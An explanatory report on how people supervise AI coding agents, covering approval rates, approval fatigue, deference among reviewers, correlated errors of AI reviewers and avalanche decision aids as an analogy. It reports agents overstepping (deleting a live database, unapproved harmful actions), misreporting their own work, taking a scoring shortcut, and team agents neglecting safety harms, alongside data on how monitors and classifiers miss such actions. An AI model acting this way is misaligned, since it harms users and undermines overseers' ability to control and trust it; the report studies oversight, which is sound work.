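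Greater capability can also make an AI seem more dangerous. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 14 of the 20 students thought the agent was more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 thought it was riskier. This is reasonable, since an agent can delete files, while a chatbot can only suggest deleting them. But the students were comparing two kinds of system, and they might still have thought a skilled agent was safer than an unskilled one.

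### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured how dangerous the same agent action seems to supervisors who differ only in how skilled they believe the agent is, and apparently no other published experiment has either. The case that an agent's reputation distorts perceived risk therefore rests on combining evidence about human experts, older automation and AI advice. The evidence that people fail to look for contrary information is stronger than the evidence that they perceive less danger.

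The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because it could adapt the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in that study went through a simulated day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Every group saw the same action descriptions, but the groups differed in which actions needed permission. A new version could instead vary what participants are told about the assistant's skill.

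Researchers could give two groups the failure rates from the earlier example of distortion, 1 in 200 and 1 in 400, and see whether the second group's estimates of the chance of harm were much less than half the first group's. They could also record who opened the script, to see whether trust reduced checking, and put a visible fault in some scripts, to test whether people who looked believed what they saw.

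The study would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, the size of the gap in perceived risk between expert and AI financial advice.

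## What records of real approvals show

No experiment has isolated the effect of an agent's reputation on perceived risk, but developers of coding agents do track how supervisors answer approval requests in everyday work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when automatic approval was new, reported 93%.

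These rates exclude the requests that users have stopped from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

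Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Those rejections show that users do refuse things, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't show overtrust

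Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%, while a careless reviewer approves 100%.

| Reviewer | Safe requests approved (of 990) | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| Careless | 990 | 10 | 100% |
| Refuses all the harmful requests and 20 safe ones | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 safe requests and no harmful ones | 960 | 10 | 97% |

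The last two reviewers both match the rate for Claude Code, but one prevents all the harm and the other prevents none.

The approval rate also depends on how common bad requests are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants decided on every action themselves during a simulated day. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required and 40.3% (96 of 238) of those that went beyond it. Because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, the overall approval rate was about 73%. If only 1 action in 100 had done so and the participants had judged no better, the rate would have been 93.6%. Some approvals of actions beyond the task were probably choices rather than mistakes, since 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

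Similar rates in two products don't imply similar judgment either. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the automatic reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests, but they may be stopping quite different kinds of action from the ones Cursor's reviewer blocks.

A company needs to know what share of harmful requests its supervisors approve, so someone has to identify the harmful ones. An expert can audit a random sample of approved requests, but harmful ones are so rare that the sample has to be large. If the careless reviewer in the example had approved all 10 harmful requests, an audit of 100 approvals would contain one of them on average, and about a third of such audits would contain none.

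The company can also get an answer sooner by planting imitation requests that look harmful but do nothing, and counting how many its supervisors approve. But planting 20 among the 1,000 would roughly triple the share of apparently harmful requests, which might make supervisors more alert than usual.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic had a research vendor run a test of this kind. Each of 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and partway through the session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

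This suggests that most of the testers weren't reading, because anyone who understood the command had reason to refuse it, whatever they thought of the agent. The result is weaker evidence about how people protect their own work, because the testers had no project at stake and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic was also arguing for automatic approval.

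The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, so the result doesn't show that it misses little in real use. In most of the misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

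The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so more of the late commands may have gone to careless testers. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

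Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for automatic approval was 2.4%. But users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If automatic approval produces more flags for trivial reasons, serious harm would make up a smaller share of flagged sessions without being any rarer overall.

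### What developers say they check

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the permission questions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

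Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and approve actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer may therefore read every line of a migration script and then approve the request to run it without looking closely.

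However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what the agent has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These findings are self-reported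 and don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

### From approving each step to watching

A more favorable interpretation is that experienced supervisors still supervise, but in a different way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

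Letting the agent edit files without approval could be the better strategy. A supervisor who has just approved 200 harmless edits may have little attention left for the migration, while one who lets the edits run might notice that the agent has started working on the live database.

However, the increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more. Users who approve each action manually can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those using automatic approval have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore double even if users stopped fewer actions in total. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions and divide the sum by the number of actions that should have been stopped. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each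 step.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. In Anthropic's data, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may just be because dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

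Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it in other ways. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, but 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so many developers at least believe they supervise in this way.

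Watching an agent works best for mistakes that develop slowly. A supervisor who sees it building the wrong feature can stop it after five minutes and lose little. Watching helps less with fast mistakes, such as when an agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds.

### What users object to, and what they miss

Session logs from outside the companies show that users often object to what the agent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, and pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7%. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so this isn't a fully independent check. Still, users who push back this often don't seem to be in awe of the agent.

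But users can only object to problems they notice. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, a scanning tool found 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote themselves. Users also kept more of the agent's output in those sessions than in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code (65% against 56%). Baumann and colleagues say this may mean that the output was better or that users examined it less, and approval rates are ambiguous in the same way.

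*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 sessions in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. About 90% of these episodes led to lost effort and trust rather than irreversible damage. This is reassuring about visible failures, but the study counted an episode only if the developer reacted in the conversation, so it would miss a migration that silently lost 30 rows.

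In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by wrongly saying it had succeeded. A supervisor who approves the next step based on the agent's summary would be especially vulnerable to this kind of error.

### Oversight in a computational biology laboratory

Supervisors can also check carefully and still miss a fault. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They weren't answering approval requests, but they had to judge an agent's work, with more time and expertise than most supervisors have.

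Passi and Singh distinguish three oversight practices: reviewing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits. The laboratory ran into difficulties with each.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance, and anyone who reviewed only the output would have passed it. The team found the shortcut by reviewing the agent's steps.

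This kind of review quickly becomes impractical. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

In the monitoring example, the task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks right. The team didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example illustrates how hard it is to know what to check more than how hard it is to keep up.

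The team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run and risked giving away the solution the test was supposed to elicit. For a supervisor outside the laboratory, the main drawback of detailed instructions is the time they take to write, since spelling out every step removes much of the benefit of delegating.

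These cases come from one laboratory that was looking for failures, so they aren't evidence of how common such failures are. But they show that a supervisor could approve bad work without trusting the agent too much. A company that plants subtle faults would therefore be testing its supervisors' skill as well as their trust.

### Telling trust, fatigue and the halo apart

A supervisor who approves almost everything without looking may have good reason to trust the agent, be worn out by requests, or credit the agent with judgment it lacks. A log of approvals looks the same in all three cases, but changing one factor at a time can separate the explanations.

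| What changes, with the rest held constant | Justified trust | Approval fatigue | Expert halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of requests rises | No change | Less checking | No change |
| The agent's reputation improves, without new evidence that it is reliable | No change | No change | Less checking |
| The agent becomes less reliable, and the supervisor can see the evidence | More checking | No change | No change |

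The last row assumes that the supervisor gets feedback, because even a supervisor whose trust is well founded can't respond to a decline they can't see. The halo would probably weaken too if the failures were bad enough to damage the agent's reputation, so it should be easiest to distinguish from trust soon after the decline begins.

The number of requests is also hard to change alone, since every harmless request adds a little evidence that the agent is safe. A break helps separate fatigue from trust and the halo effect, because a night's sleep should reduce only the fatigue. Replacing the agent mid-session with an unknown one should do the opposite, since the supervisor would be just as tired but would have no particular reason to trust or admire the new one.

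Existing studies rarely allow such comparisons. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents said they granted permission more readily if past experience or a good reputation gave them confidence in the tool or its maker. This answer doesn't separate justified trust from the halo. Another 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably, which could be sensible or excessive depending on the task. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust, and that software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

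Releases of new models provide a rough natural experiment, because a release can suddenly change an agent's reliability and reputation. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that they grew smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each release if the model's ability alone determined how long it worked. The smooth growth is also weak evidence against a halo effect that begins as soon as a better model appears. But users may need weeks to form an opinion of a new model, and they may have been attempting bigger tasks throughout this period.

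A company could run a better test on its own supervisors. It could show half of them the agent's name and hide it from the rest, then plant the same fake dangerous request early and late in the day. More approvals late in the day would suggest fatigue, and more approvals from those who saw the name would suggest that the agent's reputation mattered. To find out whether that reputation was deserved, the company would also have to measure how often the agent really made dangerous requests.

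## Deference among several reviewers

A company that worries about one supervisor deferring to a coding agent can ask several people to approve the migration on the live database. This helps a great deal if each of them checks the script and forms their own view, but much less if they rely on one another or all admire the same agent.

### When a majority is better than its members

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than a single member, and adding members improves it further. *Safety in numbers* (Ebert and Morreau, 2022) applies the theorem to skiers judging whether a slope is safe.

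Suppose three skiers each have an 80% chance of judging the slope correctly. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Ebert and Morreau also give figures for other cases, rounded here to whole percentages.

| Chance that each member is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
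| 33% | 26% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

When each person's chance of being right is below 50%, the effect reverses and a larger group does worse. Skilled people can fall below 50% because the figure describes one particular decision, not their general ability. Ebert and Morreau imagine a weak layer of snow that is much more reactive than the group's tests suggested. Each skier might then have only a 20% chance of being right, and a majority of five would be right about 6% of the time. Supervisors would be in the same position if the agent's explanation named the wrong database and nothing else on the screen contradicted it, and five good engineers might all approve the action.

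Adding reviewers can't make up for poor evidence that they all share. In the version of the theorem that Ebert and Morreau consider more realistic, as a group grows, its judgment approaches the best possible reading of its evidence, but that reading may still be wrong. So a sixth reviewer who reads the same one-line explanation adds less than someone who checks which database is live.

People can judge independently from the same evidence, as long as they don't tend to make the same mistakes. If everyone follows one skier, the group's judgment is exactly as good as that skier's. Following can be the best choice. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. A majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, so the two should follow the expert. But they need to know who the expert is, and the expert halo leads people to misjudge this. Ebert and Morreau add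 that followers may stop looking for evidence and sharing it, so the leader decides with less information than they might expect to get from companions.

### Five reviewers and one objection

Suppose five reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching a harmful action if they look at it, and a single objection stops it. If all five look independently, they stop it 99% of the time, because it gets through only when all of them miss it (0.4⁵, or about 1%). If a majority had to object, they would stop it only 68% of the time, although they would also block fewer good actions.

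If each reviewer defers 70% of the time and approves without looking, each catches 18% of harmful actions (0.3 × 0.6). If they defer independently, the five together catch 63% (1 − 0.82⁵). If they all defer on the same occasions, nobody looks at 70% of the actions, and the group catches 30% (0.3 × 0.99).

| | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always looks | 60% | 99% | 99.99% |
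| Each separately defers 70% of the time | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| All defer together 70% of the time | 18% | 30% | 30% |

Five people who defer together are therefore worse than one person who always looks if they defer more than about 39% of the time. They are still better than one person who defers equally often, so adding reviewers does no harm in itself. It does harm if the company treats five signatures as five checks and drops other precautions, or if the reviewers look less often because others are reviewing too.

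Doubling a panel from five reviewers to ten helps a lot if they defer to the agent on different requests, but hardly at all if they defer on the same ones. Busy reviewers with different schedules might skip different requests. But an agent has the same reputation with everyone who works with it, so five reviewers who never talk to each other could all approve the same migration without careful review because the agent has an excellent record.

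### How deference spreads

When people give their opinions in turn, the first few opinions can decide the outcome. Suppose five reviewers speak in order, each has an 80% chance of privately judging a request correctly, and safe and harmful requests are equally common. A reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own view. If the first two approve, the third should approve even if the request looks harmful to them, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth and fifth learn nothing from the third's approval, so they should also approve, whatever their own view. Economists call this an information cascade.

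Each reviewer in this example acts reasonably, and the group is right almost as often as it would be with independent votes (92.7% of the time, compared with 94.2%). The danger is that a unanimous verdict looks more reliable than it is. When the first two reviewers in the cascade agree, the other three always join them, so the approval log shows five opinions when only two were independent. Such a verdict is right 94.1% of the time, while a unanimous verdict from five independent reviewers would be right 99.9% of the time.

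People also go along with others when the evidence in front of them is plain. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after others secretly working with him had all given the same wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, report that Asch's participants conformed about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% if one other person gave the correct answer. They also cite a 1990 study in which conformity rose to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

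The task was easy, so wrong answers could readily be attributed to social pressure, as *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That ease also limits how well the experiments apply to approvals. A reviewer with doubts about a migration script is much less sure than someone comparing two lines, and may be right to give weight to a colleague's view. Participants could also go along with a wrong answer while privately seeing the right one.

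Such silence is easy to mistake for agreement. Ebert and Morreau cite Waters and Hans's 2009 study of 3,500 jurors, which found that more than a third of juries had at least one member who would privately have voted against the verdict. Skiers can hide their doubts in the same way. For a study reprinted in Zweifel's *Group dynamics among recreationists traveling in avalanche terrain* (2015), Zweifel and Haegeli interviewed 98 skiers in 29 groups in the Swiss Alps in early 2013. One skier described refusing to continue on a guided tour in Norway. The rest of the group agreed at once, and the skier remarked, "We just needed somebody to vocalize it."

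The guide then dug into the snow to show that it was stable, and the skier conceded that the guide was probably right. The story shows how much doubt a group can conceal, but it isn't an example of an objection saving lives. An objection gets others to say what they think, but they may all be wrong.

In one family of skiers, the daughter had more experience than her father and had taken two avalanche courses, but she named him as the leader. Although the family discussed its decisions and she had a say, he remained the main decision maker. Similarly, a team of engineers could give a manager's approval more weight than that of the person who maintains the database. Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Another skier saw the first person in a group of three set off downhill without any discussion, even though all three taught avalanche safety.

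Being in a group can also make people feel safer. A skier in one of the couples thought bigger groups were more dangerous because people in them feel secure and question less. The interviews can't show how common this is. Zweifel reports that most participants had trouble recalling what they had said to each other during a trip that had just ended. Each group was also interviewed together, so anyone who had kept quiet about a doubt on the mountain had a reason to do so again.

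McCammon had suggested that leaders make riskier decisions in larger parties, but had no count of the parties that came home safely. Zweifel and other colleagues compared ten years of accidents with surveys and counts of who was out skiing. In Switzerland, parties of four were about 1.5 times as likely to have an accident as parties of two, and parties of five about 2.3 times. In South Tyrol, Italy, the figures were 3.8 and 3.2. However, a larger party also puts more weight on the snow and has more people who might hit a weak spot. The study couldn't separate these physical causes, which have no equivalent in an approval queue, from slow decisions, poor communication or false confidence.

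To keep opinions independent, Ebert and Morreau recommend that skiers share their evidence, vote anonymously and at the same time, discuss their judgments, and then vote again. This would prevent a cascade in the first vote and reveal any private doubts. It wouldn't help with a mistake that everyone makes independently, and Ebert and Morreau acknowledge that nobody has tested their advice on groups in avalanche terrain.

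### Pooling guesses about a slope

Dassler, Fjellaksel and Morreau (2024), in *Collective Intelligence in Safety Judgements by Groups of Skiers*, tried to measure how much a group could gain by combining its members' judgments. They collected 150 judgments of the steepness of 13 slopes from students and instructors at avalanche courses in northern Norway. Some people guessed the angle by eye, and others measured it. The researchers then drew individual errors at random and averaged them to imitate groups of up to six. They counted a slope of 30 degrees or less as safe, so the dangerous mistake was to judge a steeper slope to be under 30.

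Three people guessing had a 5% chance of making this mistake on a slope of 34.2 degrees. With four people guessing, that chance came at 33.6 degrees, so the larger group could tell slightly gentler slopes from safe ones. They were about as accurate as one person measuring. Three people measuring did better still, at 32.5 degrees.

Dassler and colleagues present this as a pilot study. They drew the error curves by hand, and none of the slopes was steeper than 30 degrees, so they had to assume that people misjudge steeper slopes in the same way. Accuracy stopped improving at three or four people and then got worse. They could not explain this, and it may be noise.

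A bigger problem with applying the result to reviewers is that these groups never met, so nobody could hear a confident friend guess first. The researchers also mixed errors from different slopes at random. If one slope looked deceptively gentle to everyone, this mixing would have broken up a mistake that a real group standing below the slope would have shared. The study therefore gives something like an upper limit on what pooling can achieve, and even then one person with a measuring tool matched four without one. Similarly, running a migration script on a copy of the database may help as much as having several more people read it.

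### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding AI reviewers is enough to make up for people deferring to each other, even though AI reviewers have no manager to please. The study compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both goals with the data they had, so they had to choose which one to sacrifice.

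Each team had one manager agent and eight coding agents, each with its own part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two other models. The gap also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

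The team agents ran the whole program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Some treated the harm as another agent's problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task, they accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance, so something else must have caused most of the gap there. Even the 84% is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which agents ran the tests.

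Several of the remedies they tried resemble an approval process. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each agent's work before it counted as finished. The reviewers were separate agents, other coders or the manager, and some had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models.

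In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the system had to do to be safe, and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap. Appointing a safety lead without the document also worked well on the sepsis task but had no clear effect on the recommender.

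All five models were versions of Claude, and the agents were building software rather than judging someone else's request, so the results may not apply directly to reviewers. They still suggest that a company should name one reviewer to establish whether the whole action is safe. This could conflict with the jury theorem's assumption of independent judgments, because the other reviewers may start to defer to that person. They would need to give their own opinions first, and the named reviewer would make sure that somebody has done the check.

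### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes without deferring to anyone, because they have the same blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Buying better models from several suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

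Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is really worth. The formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. That makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many such models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

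By the same formula, five AI reviewers would be worth about two independent ones. If that meant two independent chances to catch a harmful action, at 60% each, the five would catch roughly 84% of harmful actions, rather than the 99% expected from five independent chances. In the worst case, every model would miss the same 40%, and five reviewers would catch 60%, the same as one reviewer. Kohli estimates that panels of people answering the same questions were worth four to six independent votes, so human opinions weren't fully independent either. The questions were often ambiguous, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review.

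Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This last figure is more encouraging for systems in which one reviewer's objection can stop an action, but a lone dissenting model is often wrong, and somebody would have to work out when to believe it.

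The closest evidence to approving an agent's actions comes from small experiments on AI code review in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). Claude caught all five obvious bugs every time. Detection of bugs that required domain knowledge to recognize ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model, even with a panel of four models from three families. In one case, Claude reviewed the same faulty function five times. Each time it questioned an assumption about sorting, missed the real fault and declared the code correct. A reviewer would likewise need specific knowledge to recognize that a migration is aimed at the wrong database.

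AI reviewers can also influence each other if they see each other's answers. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. Asch's human participants conformed more often, but on different tasks. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a dissenter from that group who gave the right answer made almost no difference, and a dissenter from another group made the models more likely to follow the wrong majority (21.4%, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter). One correct objection may therefore help a panel of AI reviewers less than it would help a panel of people.

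AI reviewers can still add something to human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that the human reviewers had made. Three raised 46.3%, compared with the roughly 61% expected if every point had been equally easy to find and the three had worked independently. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points had no match in the human reviews. Some of those may have been wrong, since the scientists judged 14% to 18% of all AI points incorrect, but people and AI models evidently overlook different things. A company whose reviewers are all engineers, or all AI models, may therefore gain more by adding one of the other kind than by adding another of the same kind.

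## Avalanche checklists and decision rules

Skiers who all defer to one person might still turn back if a rule from outside the group advised it. Avalanche educators have tried to supply such rules as decision aids, which are checklists, scores or formulas that turn observable signs of danger into advice to go ahead or stop. In *Avalanche decision-making frameworks*, Landrø, Pfuhl and colleagues (2020) describe the ten most common aids in Europe and North America, most of which fit on a plastic card.

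### Counting clues or limiting slope angle

Skiers using the Obvious Clues Method count how many of McCammon's seven danger signs, known by the acronym ALPTRUTH, are present. The method's recommendations are normal caution for two signs or fewer, extra caution for three or four, and not skiing the slope for five or more.

Every clue counts equally in this method. The Swiss NivoTest instead gives different weights to 25 yes-or-no questions about the weather, snow, route and party. For example, an avalanche that day adds four points and an unfit companion adds one. A route with more than 22 points counts as hazardous.

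The reduction method, which the Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter published in 1997, starts from the regional danger rating:

Residual risk = danger potential / (reduction factor 1 × reduction factor 2 × reduction factor 3)

In Munter's method, the danger potential doubles with each avalanche danger level, from 2 at level 1 to 8 at level 3. Skiers divide it by a factor for each precaution they take to get the residual risk, which should be no higher than 1. Staying on slopes under 35 degrees has a factor of 4, while avoiding north-facing slopes and keeping the group small each have a factor of 2. At level 3, a large party on slopes under 35 degrees has a residual risk of 8 / 4 = 2, which is too high. If the party also avoids north-facing slopes, the risk falls to 1. That still isn't safe, because Munter chose the limit to halve avalanche deaths.

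Munter later produced a version for beginners that uses only the rating and the slope angle. It limits skiers to slopes below 40 degrees at level 2, below 35 at level 3 and below 30 at level 4, and rules out avalanche terrain at level 5. Several later methods modify this rule. Stop or Go adds a check for danger signs such as fresh snow and recent avalanches. The SnowCard and the Graphic Reduction Method use a colored chart and consider whether the forecast lists the slope's elevation and direction as dangerous. The Norwegian After Ski Method lowers the angle limits by five degrees.

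### One slope and two answers

Suppose three friends reach a 37-degree slope on a day when the danger rating is 3. Overnight it was windy and 25 centimeters of snow fell. The slope is a known avalanche path with a gully at the bottom, but the friends have seen no avalanches or cracks, and the air is well below freezing.

| Clue | On this slope | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanches in the last 48 hours | None seen | 0 |
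| Loading by snow, wind or rain | New snow and wind | 1 |
| Path | Known avalanche path | 1 |
| Terrain trap | Gully below | 1 |
| Rating of considerable or higher | Level 3 | 1 |
| Unstable snow | No cracks or hollow sounds | 0 |
| Thaw | Below freezing | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

With four clues present, the friends may ski with extra caution. Munter's beginner rule forbids it because the slope is two degrees steeper than the limit for danger level 3.

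The two aids can also disagree in the other direction. On a 34-degree slope with the same four clues, plus a fresh avalanche nearby and snow that cracks underfoot, the count is six and the advice is to stay off, but the beginner rule allows the slope. In *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context*, Uttl, McDouall and colleagues (2012) applied several aids to more than 1,000 North American accidents. The go-or-stop advice from these two had a correlation of only .14, so a party that chose between them after seeing the slope could often get the answer it wanted.

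A trusted leader can also sway the clue count more easily than the other aid. A forecaster sets the danger rating, and anyone in the party can measure the angle with an inclinometer. Clues such as unstable snow take more judgment. If the friends heard a hollow sound on the 37-degree slope, the count would rise to five and they should turn back. But if the most respected of them said the sound meant nothing, the count would stay at four.

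### Checking the group

McCammon suggested that skiers use FACETS, the acronym for his six heuristic traps, in the field to check for social pressure and other influences on their judgment. He counted at least four cues for these traps on the trip on which Steve Carruthers died: a familiar route, a clear goal, a companion the others thought was more knowledgeable, and a meeting with another party. In the 715 accidents he studied, parties with more cues also tended to face more danger signs. The correlation was 0.42 overall and ranged from 0.29 for untrained parties to 0.56 for those with advanced training.

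McCammon's article doesn't give a number of cues at which to turn back, and any such number would be hard to choose. Friends who ski a favorite route with a respected companion already have two cues, and many such trips are sensible. Followers also have trouble noticing the expert halo, because those who overrate a leader will feel that their trust is deserved.

Zweifel's SOCIAL list instead checks relations within the group. Such a check might have helped the family in Zweifel's interviews whose most experienced skier named her less experienced father as leader. But neither FACETS nor SOCIAL assesses the stability of the slope, so a party with excellent relations and no social pressure could still ski onto a weak layer.

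### How many accidents the aids would have prevented

In *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain*, McCammon and Hägeli (2007) used the records of 751 avalanche accidents in the United States to work out how five decision aids would have performed if the parties had used them. By this measure, the aids would have prevented between 60% and 92% of the accidents.

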